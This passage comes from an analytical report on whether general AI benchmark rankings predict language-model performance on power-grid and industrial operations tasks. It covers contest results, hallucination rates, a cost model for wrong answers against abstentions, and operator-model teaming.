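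A reasonable arrangement for infrastructure benchmarks would be to keep new questions private for a year, have an outside auditor check the answer key under a confidentiality agreement, and then publish the questions that contain no protected information. Models tested later would get new questions. This takes more work than a fixed test because experts have to keep writing questions, but questions whose answers a solver can check take little effort to replace.

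## Whether general benchmark scores say anything about operational safety

Good sector-specific questions take a lot of expert time to write, check and keep private. General benchmark scores are free and often appear within days of a model's release, so a utility may choose an assistant based on a general ranking instead. People who advise against this usually give three reasons: general benchmarks contain almost no operational content, their scores do not predict performance on operational tasks, and their scoring gives a dangerous mistake the same weight as a harmless one.

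### What general benchmarks contain

*Intelligence Benchmarking*, by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes the company's Intelligence Index, a general ranking of language models based on nine tests. Version 5.0, from October 2026, gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. The tasks include automating business software, editing open-source programs and answering questions about long PDFs. None of the nine tests is devoted to running a grid, a plant or a network.

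The general benchmark AA-Omniscience tests factual knowledge of 42 topics, including engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives an example question whose answer is the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. A fuel buyer might need that figure, but it would not help an operator whose boiler has just shut down.

The EPRI Journal rightly objects that public benchmarks rarely reflect equipment constraints, protection and control, or regulatory requirements. Most sector benchmarks also differ from the job, since answering a written question about protective relays is different from responding when one operates. This problem is common across language-model benchmarks. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that fewer than 10 per cent used complete real-world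 tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16 per cent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

Bean and colleagues also show how questions borrowed from other tests can mislead. Mathematics competitions that ban calculators choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on them would not predict how it handles awkward numbers, which are common in grid studies.

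A test can still be useful if it leaves out the content of the job. Employers use general reasoning tests to choose trainees for jobs the tests don't cover, and this works if people who score higher also do better in the job. The objection about missing content therefore depends on whether benchmark scores predict operational performance.

### Whether rankings carry over

A test has predictive validity if its scores predict performance measured elsewhere. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should rank AI agents both by their average score on the original tasks and by how well their positions hold up on new ones. It is a position paper with no new experiments, and its main evidence is a contest based on AssetOpsBench. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026)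 describes the contest in detail.

The contest had one track for improving the prompt an agent uses to plan a maintenance task and another for improving the software that carries out the plan. Each entry was scored on 11 public scenarios, with results on a public leaderboard. The organisers then ran each team's best entry on 11 hidden scenarios about unfamiliar kinds of equipment. They compared the public and hidden rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

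| | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams compared | 20 | 13 |
| Average public score | 54% | 55% |
| Average hidden score | 43% | 53% |
| Correlation between public and hidden ranks | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In the execution track, a team's public rank did not predict its hidden rank. The team that led the public ranking fell from 8 correct scenarios to 5 in the hidden one, while two others rose from 5 to 7.

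Much of this reshuffling could be chance. If a team's true success rate is 55 per cent and its results on different scenarios are independent, it will get between 4 and 8 of 11 scenarios right about 87 per cent of the time. Two such short tests would often rank the teams differently even if they measured the same ability. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of −0.64 to 0.45 for the execution result and treats it as only suggestive.

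The contest also does not show whether general benchmarks predict operational performance. Both sets of scenarios were industrial, and every team used the same language model, Llama-3-70B, so the contest could not test whether a ranking of models on one set would hold on the other. If anything, the result suggests caution about sector benchmarks, because a prompt or program that does well on chillers may do badly on another machine.

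*Beyond Static Leaderboards* also cites similar results from PHMForge, a set of 99 equipment-prognosis scenarios. Agents passed 84 per cent of the tasks on bearings but 43 per cent of those on motors. When the researchers rephrased requests in the vaguer language that operators use, the pass rate fell from 81 to 49 per cent. These are changes in pass rates, not in how models rank. If every model scored 40 points lower on motors, the ranking would stay the same, but a utility that expected an 84 per cent pass rate would get about half that.

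Two studies outside infrastructure compare general benchmarks with tests of agents. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual understanding that agents need. Its model rankings correlated only moderately with those from GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions (0.59), and MMMU-Pro, a set of academic questions with images (0.67). Its spatial planning questions correlated much more strongly with an interactive test of physical tasks (0.895 across 12 models). This supports the idea behind sector benchmarks, that a test predicts best when its tasks resemble the ones that matter. In *APTBench* (2025), most correlations between general and agent benchmarks were weak, and many were negative.

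### The same models on a general index and a sector benchmark

The most useful evidence would be a comparison of twenty or more models' scores, from the same month, on a general index and an infrastructure benchmark. No such comparison appears to exist. A rough one is possible for three of the nine models in EPRI's first round, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research organisation, says the index combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale.

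| Model | EPRI multiple choice | Epoch index | 90% interval for the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 |
| o3 | 83% | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76% | 139.6 | 134.5–142.7 |

The open-weight gpt-oss-120b comes last on both the Epoch index and EPRI's questions. The other two models swap places, but their intervals on the index overlap, and the two-point gap on EPRI's questions could be chance. The match is also imperfect, because the index value for Gemini is for the March 2025 version, and the figure for gpt-oss-120b comes from a different page than the other two, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. A comparison of three models can show little more than that the rankings are not wildly different.

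GPT-5 and Grok 4 also appear together in two sources from November 2025. Each answered 39 per cent of the general questions on AA-Omniscience correctly, and they tied at 86 per cent on EPRI's multiple-choice questions. But GPT-5 scored 15 points higher on EPRI's open-ended questions. Neither the general accuracy scores nor EPRI's multiple-choice scores would have given a utility reason to expect that gap.

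### How much general ability explains

There is also a good argument that general benchmark scores are informative about operational safety, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten benchmarks and 156 models and found that a single underlying factor explained 75 per cent of the variance in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), one component explained 90 per cent over five benchmarks and 19 models.

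If infrastructure tests follow the same pattern, a sector benchmark would mostly reproduce the general ranking at great expense. Some earlier results fit this pattern and could have been predicted without engineering expertise. Large models did much better than small ones on PS-HalluBench, and GPT-6-sol beat the older GPT-5 on *IndustrialKnowEval*.

However, none of the five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests infrastructure work, and a single general factor can miss large differences in specific skills. In the same paper, HumanEval, a coding test, had almost no correlation (0.04) with MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. A sample that includes both tiny and very large models will also show a strong general factor, much as a race between children and adults would show that height predicts speed. But a utility chooses from a shortlist of strong models, which differ little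 in general ability.

Suppose a sector test has a correlation *r* of 0.87 with general ability across all models, which is about what a 75 per cent share of the variance implies. If general ability varies only a quarter as much on the utility's shortlist (*u* = 0.25), the expected correlation on the shortlist is

*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²) = 0.40

provided that the relationship is linear and the scatter around it is even. General scores would then be good for ruling out weak models but poor for choosing among the last few. This may be why the factor studies and *AgentVQA* seem to disagree, although the size of *AgentVQA*'s range of ability is unclear.

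Epoch AI already fits a curve for each benchmark that predicts a model's score from its index value. EPRI or another sector body could do the same for its own benchmark. If nearly all models fell close to the curve, the benchmark would add little to the ranking. Any models far from it would deserve a closer look.

A sector test could be worth running even if it never changed the ranking of models, because a utility also has to decide whether the best model is good enough to use. The test can indicate how many switching plans out of a hundred would contain an error, at least for the kind of plan it includes. A general index score does not indicate this error rate, and its meaning changes when the index's tests change. For example, Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index to 57 on version 5 because the tests had changed.

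### What a wrong answer costs

Model A answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly. Model B answers 85 correctly and 2 wrongly, and declines the other 13. Ordinary accuracy puts A ahead by five points. Now give each correct answer a value of 1, each wrong answer a cost of *k*, and each abstention a value of 0:

A = 90 − 10*k*

B = 85 − 2*k*

B is better when 8*k* is greater than 5, or when *k* is above 0.625. If a correct answer saves an engineer ten minutes, B is better when a wrong answer wastes more than six and a quarter minutes. In a control room, where a wrong answer could waste hours or injure somebody, B would nearly always be better.

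Abstentions also create work for whoever then has to find the answer. If each one carries a penalty of 0.5, B's total falls by 6.5 and the threshold rises to about 1.44. The result also depends on which mistakes the models make. Suppose *k* is 1 for all of A's errors and for one of B's, but 1,000 for B's other error, which is advice to energise a line that people are working on. A is then far better, although it makes five times as many mistakes. A scoring rule that treats all wrong answers alike can't reflect this, however heavily it penalises them. The benchmark author has to mark the dangerous answers in advance, as ADMITBench does with its gates.

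Most sector benchmarks do not weight errors by how serious they are. EPRI weights questions by difficulty, and DiagnosticIQ counts every wrong repair the same. Some general tests are stricter. In the Intelligence Index, a model gets no credit for an office task if it breaks one of the task's safety rules while doing it, or for a code change that fails any essential check. The objection that general benchmarks count all errors alike is therefore too broad.

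### Tests that measure guessing

AA-Omniscience also penalises guessing. It tells models to answer only if they are confident, and its main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to setting *k* at 1. It also reports a hallucination rate, which is

wrong answers / (wrong + partly correct + declined)

or, roughly, how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know. PS-HalluBench also tests abstention, on power-system questions.

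In the 2025 results, Jackson and colleagues found that models with high scores on the general index did not reliably have low hallucination rates. The same was true in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The following month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the general index but was more likely to guess.

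Three of these models have enough published figures for the cost calculation. The numbers of wrong answers below, and of Opus's correct answers, are calculated from the published scores and rates.

| Model | Intelligence Index, October 2026 | Correct, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Score if a wrong answer costs 1 | Score if it costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58 | 65 | 17 | 48 | −108 |
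| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 58 | 5 | 54 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 48 | 2 | 46 | 27 |

Opus answers the most questions correctly. Carbon is best if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and Argon is best once the harm is more than about four times the good. Argon is nine points behind Carbon on the general index, so a utility that used that index to choose among these three for high-stakes questions would have chosen the wrong model, at least for questions like these.

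These questions are deliberately hard, and the models answer from memory, so the rates would probably be lower for an assistant that can search a utility's procedures. A low rate is not enough by itself. The lowest in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get a rate of zero by declining every question, and Jackson and colleagues calculated that such a model would have come fourth on the main score among the 36 they tested.

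The Intelligence Index includes the hallucination rate, but with a weight of only 5 per cent. Reducing a model's hallucination rate from 50 to 10 per cent would raise its overall score by two points. A utility should therefore look at the separate figure for hallucination.

### Why knowing is different from helping

The UK AI Security Institute has considered a similar problem in science. *Long-Form Tasks*, a report by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink written before February 2025, argues that short knowledge questions do not show whether a model can help a person through a task. Someone carrying out a long procedure needs steps that fit together, in the right order and in enough detail to follow. A model might answer a question about each step correctly and still be unable to produce a workable plan.

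In their view, the best evidence comes from a human uplift study. One group works on a task with a language model, while a control group has only the internet and the same amount of time. The difference between the groups' results measures what the model adds. Such studies are slow and expensive, so the institute developed long written tasks as a substitute. In one, a model writes full instructions for genetically modifying a petunia, and other models grade the result against an expert's rubric.

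Human experts checked a small sample of the plans that the automatic graders had judged feasible, and marked down more than 70 per cent of them. Many of the plans did not name a specific component that the rubric required. The models in that test are now old, but long instructions are still difficult to grade. Pencharz and colleagues also point out that a written plan involves no trial and error, although the hardest part of laboratory work may be finding out why something failed. Similarly, writing a switching plan does not involve finding out why a breaker failed to open.

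In an uplift study for infrastructure, trained operators would handle the same simulated incidents with and without the assistant. Operators vary in skill, so each one should work under both conditions, in a random order.

### What neither kind of score measures

A study like that would measure how well the operator and the model perform together, which no score for the model alone can show. Suppose an operator working alone handles 90 of 100 incidents correctly, and a model gives the right advice in 94. If the operator always follows the advice, the pair gets 94 right. But if the operator corrects 3 of the model's 6 errors and wrongly overrules 8 of its 94 correct recommendations, the pair gets 89 right, one fewer than the operator alone. A more accurate model could even make results worse if operators stopped checking it. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* acknowledges that it has no data linking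 its rankings to false alarms, incidents or how often operators override a system.

Benchmark scores also don't measure how likely several sites are to fail together. Suppose 50 utilities each use an assistant that misreads a certain pattern of alarms 2 per cent of the time. If the assistants fail independently, a storm that produces this pattern everywhere will cause one of them to misread it on average, and the chance that ten or more do so is less than one in a million. If all 50 use the same model and it fails in the same way everywhere, there is a 2 per cent chance that they all fail at once. Each assistant is 98 per cent accurate in both cases, but only the second could turn a local problem into a regional one. Testing for this would require running the same incident with the different models, prompts and documents that neighbouring companies use, and counting how often they fail together.

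Questions about rare emergencies barely affect a benchmark's average score. If 20 of its 2,000 questions concern emergencies, a model could get all 20 wrong and still score 99 per cent. Reporting those 20 separately would help, but even 20 correct answers would leave wide uncertainty about how reliably the model handles emergencies. Limit discovery in Stormbreaker can show when a model fails as alarms multiply, but it can't show what a tired operator would do with the model's last plausible answer.
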